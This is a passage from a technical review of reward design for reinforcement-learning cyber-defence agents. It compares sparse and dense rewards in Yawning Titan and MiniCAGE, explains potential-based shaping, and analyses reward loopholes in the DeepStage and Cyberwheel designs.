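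In MiniCAGE, the sparse penalty failed in a different way. The agent lost a point only when the attacker disrupted the operational server, which happened 4.93 times per episode, more often than with any other reward. These agents had plenty of room to improve but did not learn how because, as in the earlier ten-step example, the penalty came too late for them to tell which decision had been wrong.

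### Is it the sign or the sparsity?

All three rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan consist only of penalties, and the two that did well include a bonus. Bates and colleagues therefore used a 10-node network to test whether the sign of the rewards explained the difference.

The researchers first subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, making it 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. This version did about as well as the original. When the attacker moved first, all 25 agents found the best policy under both rewards. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, 20 agents found it with the shifted reward and 10 with the original. The researchers also replaced the dense penalty with a dense bonus of +1 for every node that was not compromised. The bonus did about as badly as the penalty, with 1.64 compromised nodes compared with 1.82. The best possible score was 0.9.

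So neither the sign nor, strictly, the number of steps with a non-zero reward was the main cause. The shifted version gives −1 at every step until the network is clean, so a struggling agent receives a dense reward. Like the original, it takes only two values, one for a clean network and one for everything else.

A second test added different constants to the same reward. At first the constant strongly affected the results, which the researchers traced to their version of PPO. It limits the combined size of each update to the actor and the critic. A constant reward at every step adds up to a large return, which the critic has to learn before its predictions are accurate. The critic's large corrections used up most of the limit, leaving little for changes to the policy. After the researchers separated the two networks, gave each its own limit and adjusted some settings, almost all the agents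 without decoys reached their best possible score, whatever the constant.

This finding may also help explain why the dense rewards did badly. When the attacker moves first, the sparse positive and dense negative rewards have the same best policy, which is to restore the entry node in every step. An agent that follows it gets +1 per step under the sparse reward and no penalty under the dense one. The agents trained with the dense reward therefore did badly because they failed to find this policy, not because the reward steered them towards the wrong goal.

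One possible reason is scale. The dense penalty grows with the number of compromised nodes, up to 50 points per step, and these agents' average returns ranged from about −490 to −1,030. Returns under the sparse positive reward always lie between 0 and 100. Large critic errors could have outweighed the policy updates here too. The dense bonus does not rule this out, because its range is as wide as the penalty's. A fair test would divide the dense penalty by the number of nodes, so that both rewards had a range of 1. Dividing the penalties by 10 ruined the score against Meander in 2023, so such a change can matter, but that result does not show whether it would help or hurt here.

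### Mixed results in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE the differences between rewards were smaller, and not all of them favoured the sparse rewards. The table gives the PPO results, with counts averaged per 100-step episode.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.24–1.34 | 1.23–1.48 | 2.66–2.87 | 1.31–1.51 |
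| Score in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Root access gained on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Root access gained on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Root access gained on user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores of user hosts | 62.93 | 62.86 | 6.67 | 16.31 |
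| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 5.18 | 4.76 | 57.36 |

On average, the attacker held 1.29 machines under the sparse positive reward and 1.41 under the standard one, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. With DQN, the averages were 1.48 and 1.57 respectively, a gap of similar size.

Agents trained on the sparse positive reward kept the attacker among the user hosts and did almost all their restoring there. Agents trained on the standard reward repeatedly let the attacker into the enterprise subnet and restored machines there. The standard-reward agents also restored more often in total, 86 times per episode compared with 66, even though only the standard reward penalises restoring.

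But the sparse positive agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, 0.28 times per episode against 0.03. The defence's main purpose in CAGE 2 is to prevent this. The sparse positive-negative reward, which includes a penalty for disruption, led to even more disruption, at 2.56 times per episode. The worst results were also worse under both of these sparse rewards. The paper's general conclusion that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies holds in Yawning Titan but not in CAGE 2. The finished agents were also no more alike, with a DR′ of 0.46 for the sparse positive reward and 0.31 for the standard one.

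The ground truth score favours the sparse agents in this gym because it is based on the number of compromised machines, and the sparse positive reward is given when there are none. The standard reward gives more weight to servers and disruptions. When Bates and colleagues scored the same agents on the standard reward, the agents trained on it had a better mean per step than the sparse positive agents (−0.99 against −1.37) but a worse median (−1.09 against −0.97). The means and medians differ in this way because the sparse agents usually did slightly better but occasionally did much worse.

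The researchers attribute the low mean to disruptions, each of which carries a 10-point penalty. Based on their own counts, disruptions seem to explain only a small part of it. An extra 0.25 disruptions per episode would lower the reward by 2.5 points, while the gap between the means amounts to 38 points over 100 steps. A few episodes in which the attacker held servers for a long time could account for the rest, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

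They offer two explanations for the disruptions. The agents may not have explored enough, which better training settings might fix. Or the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker busy close to its target. They consider that strategy untenable on a real network. It is certainly risky, since the attacker gained root access on the operational server eight times per episode and was then one move from disrupting it. Whether it is worse than the alternative depends on how much harm a disruption does. If the server controls a power station, 0.28 disruptions per episode could be unacceptable, even if the other machines are never compromised.

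The standard agents may also be a weak benchmark. The 2026 agents averaged −0.99 per step, or −99 per episode, with restoring alone accounting for about 86 points of the loss. The retrained competition winner in the 2023 study lost only 16 points against the same attacker. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the earlier agent had a special rule for decoys, different settings and three times as many training episodes, and it ran on the original simulator. Still, a gap this large suggests that the 2026 agents were far from the best policy for their own reward. The experiment therefore compares the rewards under default training settings, and a better-trained dense agent might have reversed the small difference in the ground truth score.

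In the lay summary on the conference's website, Bates and colleagues write that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The results support the claim about size but suggest the opposite about realism, since the advantage was large in the abstract gym and small in the more detailed one.

### The clean network at the start

Every episode in these experiments began with a clean network or, in MiniCAGE, with the attacker confined to its starting host, a host excluded from the sparse reward calculation. The defender could therefore earn the sparse reward from the first step. The reward was sparse only in that few of the network's possible states produced it.

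The next table gives the published returns of PPO agents in Yawning Titan, averaged over all network sizes. The sparse positive reward is 1 or 0 at each step, so the second column is the average number of steps out of 100 in which the sparse positive agents received a 1.

| Setting | Steps with a reward | Compromised nodes, sparse positive | Compromised nodes, dense negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first, no decoys | 100.0 | 0.90 | 3.22 |
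| Attacker first, decoys | 100.0 | 0.90 | 4.13 |
| Defender first, decoys | 93.5 | 0.27 | 2.98 |
| Random order, decoys | 25.1 | 6.91 | 11.75 |
| Random order, no decoys | 8.4 | 7.73 | 11.19 |
| Defender first, no decoys | 5.6 | 5.11 | 3.10 |

The dense reward performed better only in the last row, where the sparse reward was given least often. The frequency in the second column is partly a result of good defence as well as a cause of it, but in the last row the turn order alone limited the sparse reward to about 10 steps in 100.

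The sparse positive-negative reward may be an exception. Its average in that setting was 1.11, much better than the dense reward's. But the paper lists a score of 14.31 for its 50-node network, and an average that included this score could not be as low as 1.11. A misplaced decimal point would explain the conflict, since 1.43 fits the paper's other averages.

Recovery starts with the attacker already in several machines, but none of these episodes started that way. In the 50-node network with the attacker moving first and no decoys, if an untrained defender chooses at random from 51 actions (one scan and 50 restores), the first step from a clean start has about a 12 per cent chance of ending with a clean network. This happens if the attacker does nothing (a chance of 0.1) or if it attacks and the defender happens to restore the entry node (0.9 × 1/51). Over the 25,000 episodes of training,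 an agent that never improved would collect nearly 3,000 rewards in first steps alone.

Now suppose the attacker holds ten nodes at the start and takes one more with each attack, while the defender can clean one per step. Even a defender that never wastes a move reduces the number of compromised nodes only when the attacker does nothing, which happens in one step out of ten. It takes 100 steps on average to clean the network, which is the whole episode, and it earns its first reward in only a little over half of its episodes. An untrained defender, which mostly restores nodes that are already clean, would almost never earn one. The penalty per node, by contrast, would change as soon as the number of compromised nodes fell.

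Bates and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

The trained agents may also not know how to recover a badly compromised network. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents used restore in all 100 steps, and their perfect score means that they kept cleaning the entry node. A policy that has learned only this would be no help in a network with ten compromised nodes, because it would leave the other nine alone. Agents see damaged networks early in training, when they defend badly, but less often as they improve.

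### Sparse rewards when the goal is far away

Research outside cyber defence suggests that the distance to the goal matters more than sparsity alone. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses the simplest case, in which actions have deterministic results and the algorithm updates its estimates for all states at once. With a reward of B only at the goal, a state d steps away has a value of zero until the d-th round of updates, when its value becomes γᵈ⁻¹B, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore needs as many rounds as there are steps from the start to the goal before it can find its way. A defender that starts one or two steps from a clean network needs only one or two rounds, while a six-stage recovery would need at least six. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to find the goal first. Sowerby and colleagues,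 whose agent had to cross a whole chain of states to reach its reward, concluded that sparse rewards are hard to learn from.

Sparse rewards can still work when the goal is many steps away. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to a target. Some agents received a reward based on their distance from the target. Others lost 1 point per step until they arrived, which the researchers class as sparse because the reward never changes along the way. The second group learned more slowly but eventually reached the target about three times as fast as the first in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one. They also matched or beat the first group when both were scored on the distance-based reward.

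The number of times the untrained agent reached the target by chance predicted whether training would succeed. Using a rule of thumb of 10 arrivals in 20,000 steps, Vasan and colleagues trained four kinds of real robot from camera images within two to three hours each. The threshold depends on their algorithm and settings, but the same check would be easy to run on a cyber gym before training. In the previous section's example of six stages and ten actions, a random agent would complete recovery about 300 times in 20,000 steps if mistakes did nothing, but only about 0.02 times if any mistake undid all progress. By this rule, a single final reward would be more than enough to train the agent in the first case but far from enough in the second.

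### How to test the limit

An easy first test is to train agents as Bates and colleagues did, using their published code, then place them in a network where the attacker already holds 1, 5 or 10 nodes and count how many steps each agent takes to clean it. If the agents trained with sparse rewards fail to clean the network, they have learned to keep a network clean but not to recover one.

The main experiment would train agents from those starting points with the same rewards, turn orders and number of runs, changing only the number of nodes compromised at the start. The researchers should rescale the dense penalty to the range of the sparse reward, so that an effect of scale is not mistaken for an effect of sparsity. The defender would also need decoys or some way to isolate nodes, and episodes long enough for a good policy to finish cleaning the network. Before training, the researchers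 would record how often a random agent cleans the network. If the clean start explains the 2026 result, the sparse reward's advantage should shrink as the number of compromised nodes rises, and disappear once a random agent rarely succeeds.

A third group of agents, trained on the sparse reward but from progressively harder starting positions, would show why agents trained on the sparse reward fall behind. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a robot first from positions close to the goal and then from positions further away. It finds new starting positions by taking a few random actions from earlier ones where the robot sometimes but not always succeeds. In a cyber gym, training could begin with one compromised node and let the attacker make a few more moves before each later round. If the third group performed as well as the agents trained on the dense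 reward, the sparse reward would be adequate but hard to reach. If it still did worse, the problem would be the sparse reward itself.

Even this would test only the cleaning of machines. Testing stages such as the preservation of evidence would require a simulator that includes them.

### Advice for designers

The 2026 study recommends sparse rewards tied to the goal as the default for cyber gyms, but warns that the reward should mark success rather than failure. It also recommends random turn orders, scores that do not depend on the training reward, and measures of risk and reliability alongside the average.

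Hicks and colleagues give similar advice in their guidelines from the workshop of specialists. They say designers should justify the reward by the purpose of the defence and document their reasons. Designers should also avoid building detailed rules of thumb into the reward values, and should reward only a few situations that the agent can feasibly reach. To help agents learn from such a reward, Hicks and colleagues suggest training on small, simple networks before moving to larger ones. The guidelines are not independent support for sparse rewards, because they cite the 2025 and 2026 experiments and share two authors with them.

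For recovery, the important condition is that the agent can feasibly reach the reward. If episodes start in the middle of an attack, the designer cannot rely on a clean start to meet this condition.

Hicks and colleagues recommend recording the average return, which hosts the attacker reaches and how often, and where the defender acts. This advice applies to any reward. In MiniCAGE, counts like these revealed the extra disruptions, which the ground truth score had not shown.

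## Adding rewards for progress without changing the goal

When an episode starts in the middle of an attack, an agent may almost never earn a reward that requires full recovery of the network. Rewarding each stage of recovery can help, but a careless bonus can give the agent an easier way to earn reward than recovering the network. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in progress, so the agent loses the bonus if that progress is undone.

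### Bonuses an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose a defender earns 1 point each time it completes a stage and another 10 when all six stages are complete. The episode ends at full recovery or after 100 steps, and every action takes one step. Recovering the network earns 16 points. But if the defender can block and reopen traffic, as in CAGE 4, it can contain the attack, undo the containment and contain it again. Over 100 steps, it can complete the containment stage 50 times and earn 50 points without ever recovering the network.

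The best-known case of this is in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for moving towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot soccer, in which the rewards for getting the ball outweigh the reward for scoring.

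A larger final reward would help, but the size needed would depend on the length of the episode. In the containment example, it would have to exceed 44 points for episodes of 100 steps and 244 points for episodes of 500. Another option is to reward each stage only once. This stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but once it has received its point for containment, it loses nothing if the containment lapses.

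Rewarding progress at every step is also risky. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewards for how good a state is with rewards for improvement. If the agent received the share of completed stages as its reward at each step, it would score highest by completing five of the six stages and then making no further progress. Over 100 steps, this would give it about 82 points, compared with 3.5 if it finished all six stages in six steps and ended the episode.

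### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

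Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends and γ is below 1, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

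The argument also works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the original action-value, the new one is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The same number comes off every action available in state s, so the actions keep their order.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may change which policy is best. The bonuses and the curiosity reward that Bates and colleagues tried in CAGE 2 in 2023 were not potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

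### A potential for the six stages

A simple potential for recovery is minus the share of unfinished stages. It is −1 before the response begins, −5/6 after one stage and 0 at full recovery. These are the extra rewards for γ = 0.99:

| Stages complete before the action | Action completes a stage | Nothing changes | A stage lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.175 | +0.010 | – |
| 1 | +0.173 | +0.008 | −0.157 |
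| 2 | +0.172 | +0.007 | −0.158 |
| 3 | +0.170 | +0.005 | −0.160 |
| 4 | +0.168 | +0.003 | −0.162 |
| 5 | +0.167 | +0.002 | −0.163 |

An agent can no longer gain extra reward by containing the attack and then letting the containment lapse. Doing so gains it 0.175 − 0.99 × 0.157 ≈ 0.020 over the two steps, the same amount it would gain by doing nothing.

The proof requires the small reward for doing nothing. An agent that did nothing forever would collect a total of 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1 point from the shaping. An agent that recovers the network in six steps also collects 1 point from the shaping, only sooner, so the original reward still has to make recovery better than doing nothing.

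Shaping helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback. In the earlier example where any mistake undid all progress, a signal at each stage cut the search from about 1.1 million steps to 210. For example, with a penalty of 1 per step, no discounting and a potential equal to minus the number of unfinished stages, an action that completes a stage earns −1 + 1 = 0, one that achieves nothing earns −1, and one that lets a stage lapse earns −2. The agent can rank the three actions after trying each once.

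That potential works so well because it equals the value function of an agent that completes one stage per step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that estimate action-values, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the value of each state. If the guess is bad, the agent has to unlearn it, and learning can be slower than without shaping.

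Shaping cannot repair a reward that favours the wrong policy. In the earlier evidence example, an agent that skips copying the disks scores 120 points more than one that copies them. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the gap remains 120 points. If the potential instead ends at −1/6 because one stage is missing, the gap shrinks by only a sixth of a point.

### Episodes that end before recovery

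The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, which isn't the case when an episode stops partway through recovery. In the earlier example of a six-step recovery in five-step episodes, with only a final reward, an agent that completes five stages scores the same as one that does nothing. With shaping and no discounting, the first agent gets an extra −1/6 − (−1) = 5/6 of a point and the second gets 0.

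A designer may welcome this, since the first agent has done better, but the shaping now changes the goal and can conflict with the original reward. If cleaning a host raises the potential by 2 points, restoring a compromised user host in the last step of a CAGE 2 episode changes from a net loss of 0.9 points under the original reward to a net gain of 1.1 with shaping. Restoring the host may be better for a real network, but it lowers the competition score.

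There are two ways to keep the original goal. One is to set the potential to zero at the cut-off, whatever state the network is in. In the five-step example, the idle agent then receives a full point at the last step, and the other agent receives a third of a point on top of the four-sixths it has earned. Both agents total 1, so they tie again. The large reward at the end can also disrupt learning, because an agent that cannot see the time step cannot predict it.

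The other way is to treat the task as continuing after the cut-off. The learning algorithm then adds the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In the shaped problem, that estimate should be V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the original value function, so the leftover Φ(s_T) cancels. This suits episodes that are cut short only for convenience in training. If the agent hands over to a human team at the cut-off, the designer should include the value of a partly recovered network in the original reward.

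### When the defender cannot see its progress

The potential above depends on the recovery state, which the defender cannot observe directly. During training, the simulator can compute the potential from its complete record. The policy still chooses actions from observations alone, and it does not need the potential after training.

The guarantee survives because the telescoping sum depends only on the sequence of states, not on what the agent knows about them. If h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, its new action-values are

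Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − E[Φ(s) | h]

where the last term is the average potential of the states that h leaves possible. This term is the same for every action, so the order of the actions does not change.

However, the rewards become noisier. Suppose a host is compromised in three out of ten cases where the agent sees a particular observation, and restoring a compromised host completes a stage. Ignoring discounting, restoring the host earns 1/6 in those three cases and nothing in the other seven. The agent has to learn the average, 0.05, from outcomes that look random to it. The simulator must also keep a record of each stage, which CAGE 2 does not do for evidence or hardening. The method stops working if the agent continues to learn on a live network, where nobody has the complete record.

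The alternative is to compute the potential from the agent's own estimate of the recovery state. The sum still telescopes even if the estimate is wrong, because the potential is a function of the agent's history. But individual rewards can be misleading. If the agent analyses a server and discovers an intrusion, its estimate of its progress falls and it receives a penalty for investigating. If alerts disappear from the observation once reported, as they do in CAGE 4, the estimate may rise without any repair. Later rewards cancel these errors, but an untrained agent may first avoid investigating for a long time. If the episode is cut off with a non-zero potential, some errors never cancel, and the agent gains by ending the episode unaware of an intrusion.

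An estimator that improves during training adds another complication, because the potential of the same state changes over time. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the theory, credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the result to potentials that vary with time. In that version, the number the agent receives for reaching a state must equal the number it gives up on leaving it. If the estimator changed between those two calculations, the numbers would not cancel.

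### Shaping with a threat score

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, tested a potential based on what the defender can see. The potential is the negative of a threat score, which rises with the severity of the compromises and the importance of the hosts. They compared their own method against this baseline. In their method, a language model suggests a response when an intrusion spreads to a new host, and the agent earns a bonus of up to 0.01 for taking the suggested action or a related one. That bonus is not potential-based, and they do not claim that it preserves the best policy.

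They trained PPO agents on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, tried the potential at three scales and evaluated each agent over 20 episodes. The table gives average returns at the end of training, and the third column shows those for the best of the three scales.

| Gym and attacker | PPO without shaping | PPO with the threat potential | PPO with language-model advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
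| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Adding the potential made the agents perform worse in three of the four settings. In CAGE 2 it gave a small advantage after 100,000 steps (−88.1 against −89.7 for B-line, and −132.7 against −139.9 for Meander), but plain PPO had overtaken it by 300,000 steps. These results are consistent with the proof, which concerns the best policy, not the policy an agent finds in limited time.

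The threat score may have added little because the CAGE rewards already penalise compromises of important hosts at every step. A potential built from the same facts mostly repeats those penalties, with added noise from missed and false alarms. Martinez and colleagues did not test a potential that recorded stages absent from the reward.

### Shaping with the experience of earlier agents

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025), Palmer, Swaby and colleagues built a potential from what earlier agents had learned. They wanted defenders that could cope with attackers that also learn, so they used the double oracle algorithm, which keeps a growing collection of policies for each side. Each round, the algorithm finds the best mixture of each side's existing policies, then trains a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the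 defenders' mixture. It stops when neither side can gain by adding another policy. The process is slow because every round requires training new agents.

Every earlier defender comes with a value function, and Palmer and colleagues average these functions to get the potential:

Φ(s) = Σₖ μₖ Z(Vₖ(s))

Vₖ is the value function of earlier agent k, and μₖ is that agent's weight in the current mixture. Z rescales each value function to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because agents trained against different opponents may have values on very different scales.

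In an invented example, two earlier defenders have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their rescaled values are −1 and −0.5 while the attacker holds an enterprise server, and +1 and 0 after the defender cleans it. The potential rises from −0.85 to 0.7, so with γ = 0.99 the new defender's extra reward for the repair is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.85 ≈ 1.54, before scaling. Palmer and colleagues multiply this reward by a constant that sets the strength of the shaping.

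The shaping provably preserves the algorithm's guarantees. While one side trains, the other side's mixture stays fixed, so the opponent is part of the environment and the 1999 proof applies. A policy that is close to the best with shaping is equally close to the best without it, which matters because neural networks rarely find the exact best response.

Palmer and colleagues tested the approach in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 and report that it can produce significantly stronger defenders than training without it. Learning attackers also struggled to find new ways past these defenders. This is the best evidence in favour of potential-based shaping in a cyber gym, and the approach fits Ng and colleagues' advice to use an approximate value function as the potential. Its use for recovery is limited because the earlier agents learned their values from the gym's reward, so the potential doesn't reflect stages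 that never affect that reward, such as preserving evidence.

In *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta (2026) shaped the reward using current information about the network instead of earlier agents. In a simulated network defence game, he periodically added the importance of each node and the state of compromise to the defender's reward. He reports significantly faster learning and more effective policies across several network layouts. Periodic additions are guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged only if each one covers the whole change in potential since the last. A plain bonus for the network's condition at those moments would change the goal. Node importance and compromise describe the damage an attacker has done, which is only part of the recovery state.

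### DeepStage

Other designs reward progress without using a potential. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, trained a defender against attacks that move through a series of stages. They built a testbed of six virtual machines and one attacking machine, and ran variants of ten scripted attack campaigns. The defender estimates the attacker's stage from system logs and network alerts and chooses among 29 actions. The reward, however, uses the true stage, which the software controlling the attacks records. It is

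R = αₖ × S − βₖ × 0.1 × C(a)

S is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays where it is and 0 if it advances. C(a) is the cost of the action, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.9 for rolling a machine back to a snapshot. The weights αₖ and βₖ depend on the attacker's stage k.

Ignoring weights and costs, the defender earns 0 + 1 over two steps when the attacker advances one stage and then falls back. That averages 0.5 per step, the same as holding the attacker still. But S does not depend on how far the attacker moves. If the attacker advances two stages in one step and the defender pushes it back in two, the defender earns 0 + 1 + 1, an average of 0.67 per step. The defender can therefore earn more by losing ground quickly and regaining it slowly than by holding the attacker still.

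The stage weights make this worse. The next table uses the weight for the stage at the start of each step, as the formula is written.

| Attacker's stage | αₖ | Average reward for holding the attacker there | Average for losing one stage and regaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. None (normal operation) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1. Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2. Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
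| 3. Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4. Lateral movement | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5. Command and control | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6. Exfiltration (stealing data) | 2.0 | 1.00 | – |

At every stage, the defender now earns more by losing a stage and regaining it than by holding. The action costs are too small to reverse this. Even if pushing the attacker back from exfiltration takes the action with the highest cost, that cost is 2.0 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which lowers the average from 1.00 to about 0.91. If the weight instead came from the stage at the end of the step, losing and regaining one stage would earn only as much as holding, before costs.

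Under either reading, the defender earns 1.00 per step while the attacker stays at exfiltration and 0.15 per step when there is no attacker in the network. Pushing the attacker from exfiltration out of the network, one stage per step, earns 7.1 points over six steps before costs. From the eighth step onwards, a defender that left the attacker at exfiltration has earned more in total.

The published weights also conflict with Phan and colleagues' explanation of them. They write that βₖ typically falls in later stages, so that disruptive actions are penalised less when the danger is greatest, but their values for βₖ rise from 0 to 2.0. From reconnaissance onwards, αₖ and βₖ are almost equal, so the weights scale the whole reward but hardly change the balance between security and cost within a stage.

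The trained defender nevertheless kept the attacker from reaching critical stages, such as command and control or exfiltration, in 84.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 76.7 per cent for a version with every weight set to 1 and 68.5 per cent for an earlier method based on attack graphs. The flawed weights did better than equal weights, perhaps because larger rewards in late stages made the agent learn more from dangerous situations. Phan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so part of the gap may be chance. A scripted attacker may also give the defender few chances to hold it at one stage. More training, or an attacker that the defender could hold in place, might expose the incentive to do so.

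With an undiscounted potential of −k/6, where k is the attacker's stage, the defender would gain 1/6 for each stage the attacker fell back and lose 1/6 for each stage it advanced. These gains and losses would cancel whenever the attacker returned to the stage where it started. The defender would need a separate reward for the goal itself, such as a penalty for each step in which the attacker is present.

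DeepStage's actions cover recovery better than those of the CAGE gyms. The defender can take a snapshot of a machine's memory, change passwords, delete the attacker's footholds, patch software and restore files from a backup. But its reward depends on the attacker's stage, so it doesn't track recovery. Once the attacker is gone, the defender receives the same 0.15 per step, before penalties, whether or not it has restored the files. Taking a memory snapshot incurs a penalty and earns no direct reward.

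### A reward that follows the attacker's moves

A design from October 2026 attaches rewards to single events. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used the gym Cyberwheel with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. An upper-level controller picks a subnet to defend every five steps, and a lower-level controller picks the action. The main terms of the reward are:

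| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker finds machines, scans ports or gathers information | −1, −2 or −5 |
| Attacker moves to another host | −10 |
| Attacker escalates its access | −20 |
| Attacker disrupts its target | −50 |
| Defender catches the attacker | +10 |
| Defender diverts the attacker into a decoy or blocks its movement | +15 |
| Defender protects a critical asset | +25 |
| Defender isolates a host | −1, then −0.1 per step |
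| Defender keeps a decoy running | −0.1 per step |
| Defender isolates a host unnecessarily | −10 |

The penalties rise as the attack advances, which warns the defender early of a disruption. But the defender can earn bonuses only while an attacker is active. If the attacker moves to one host and the defender blocks its next move, the defender loses 10 points and gains 15, for a net gain of 5. Once the attacker is shut out for good, the defender earns no more bonuses. The defender can therefore score more by keeping an attack going than by ending it, as in the containment example.

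None of the bonuses rewards a stage of recovery beyond containment, and the defender could not complete such a stage because it can only place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing. An isolated host stays compromised and offline until the episode ends.

Doppalapudi and colleagues compared PPO controllers, which they retrained for each network size, with language models that had no training on the task. In the table below, "movement" is the percentage of steps in which the attacker took a new host, and "disruption" is the percentage in which it disrupted its target.

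| Hosts | PPO, movement | PPO, disruption | Llama-3.3-70B, movement | Llama-3.3-70B, disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 14.88 | 5.10 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 1,010 | 17.95 | 15.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The language model's success shows that a far better defence was possible with the same three actions, but it is not evidence for the reward, which was not used to train the model. The PPO agents may have missed that defence because the larger networks were too hard to learn, or because they found that a continuing attack earned more reward.

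The published results list the attacker's successes but not the defenders' returns, which would distinguish between the two explanations. If the language model also earned a higher return than the PPO agents, the PPO agents had not learned to maximise the reward. If the PPO agents earned more even though the attacker disrupted its target in 15 per cent of steps, the problem was the bonuses.

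## Rewards and policies that keep track of stages

A bonus for a single event, such as a blocked move or a wiped disk, does not depend on what happened earlier, but some recovery goals depend on the order of events. For example, a defender may have to copy the evidence before wiping the disk, and the disk ends up clean whether or not the evidence was copied first. To learn such a goal, an agent needs a record of the stages it has completed.

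### Goals that depend on history

Suppose a simulator describes a server only by whether its disk is infected or clean. One defender copies the disk before wiping it, and another wipes it straight away. Both end with a clean disk, so a reward based on the disk's final state is the same for both.

A bonus for copying an infected disk does not solve the problem, because the defender can collect it repeatedly by copying the same disk. Both the reward and the policy need to account for whether the disk has already been copied. A policy that always picks the same action for the same infected disk either copies it forever or wipes it without copying it first.

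One extra fact in the state, whether the defender holds a copy of the infected disk, is enough to fix both:

| Disk | Copy held | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | No | Copy the disk |
| Infected | Yes | Wipe the disk |
| Clean | Yes | Goal achieved, reward of 1 |
| Clean | No | Evidence lost, no reward |

What the designer includes in the state therefore partly determines whether a goal depends on history. If a simulator modelled the evidence store as well as the disk, its state would already contain the missing fact.

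### What a reward on the current state cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether a designer can always write a reward that captures a given task. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but can choose which direction. No reward based on its position makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

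An invented example from network defence shows why. Two servers back each other up, and the defender must patch exactly one of them tonight so that the other keeps running. The defender visits server 1 and then server 2, and its state records only which server it is visiting. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rewards for patching each server, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for leaving each alone.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
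|---|---|---|
| Patch server 1 only | Yes | p₁ + n₂ |
| Patch server 2 only | Yes | n₁ + p₂ |
| Patch both | No | p₁ + p₂ |
| Patch neither | No | n₁ + n₂ |

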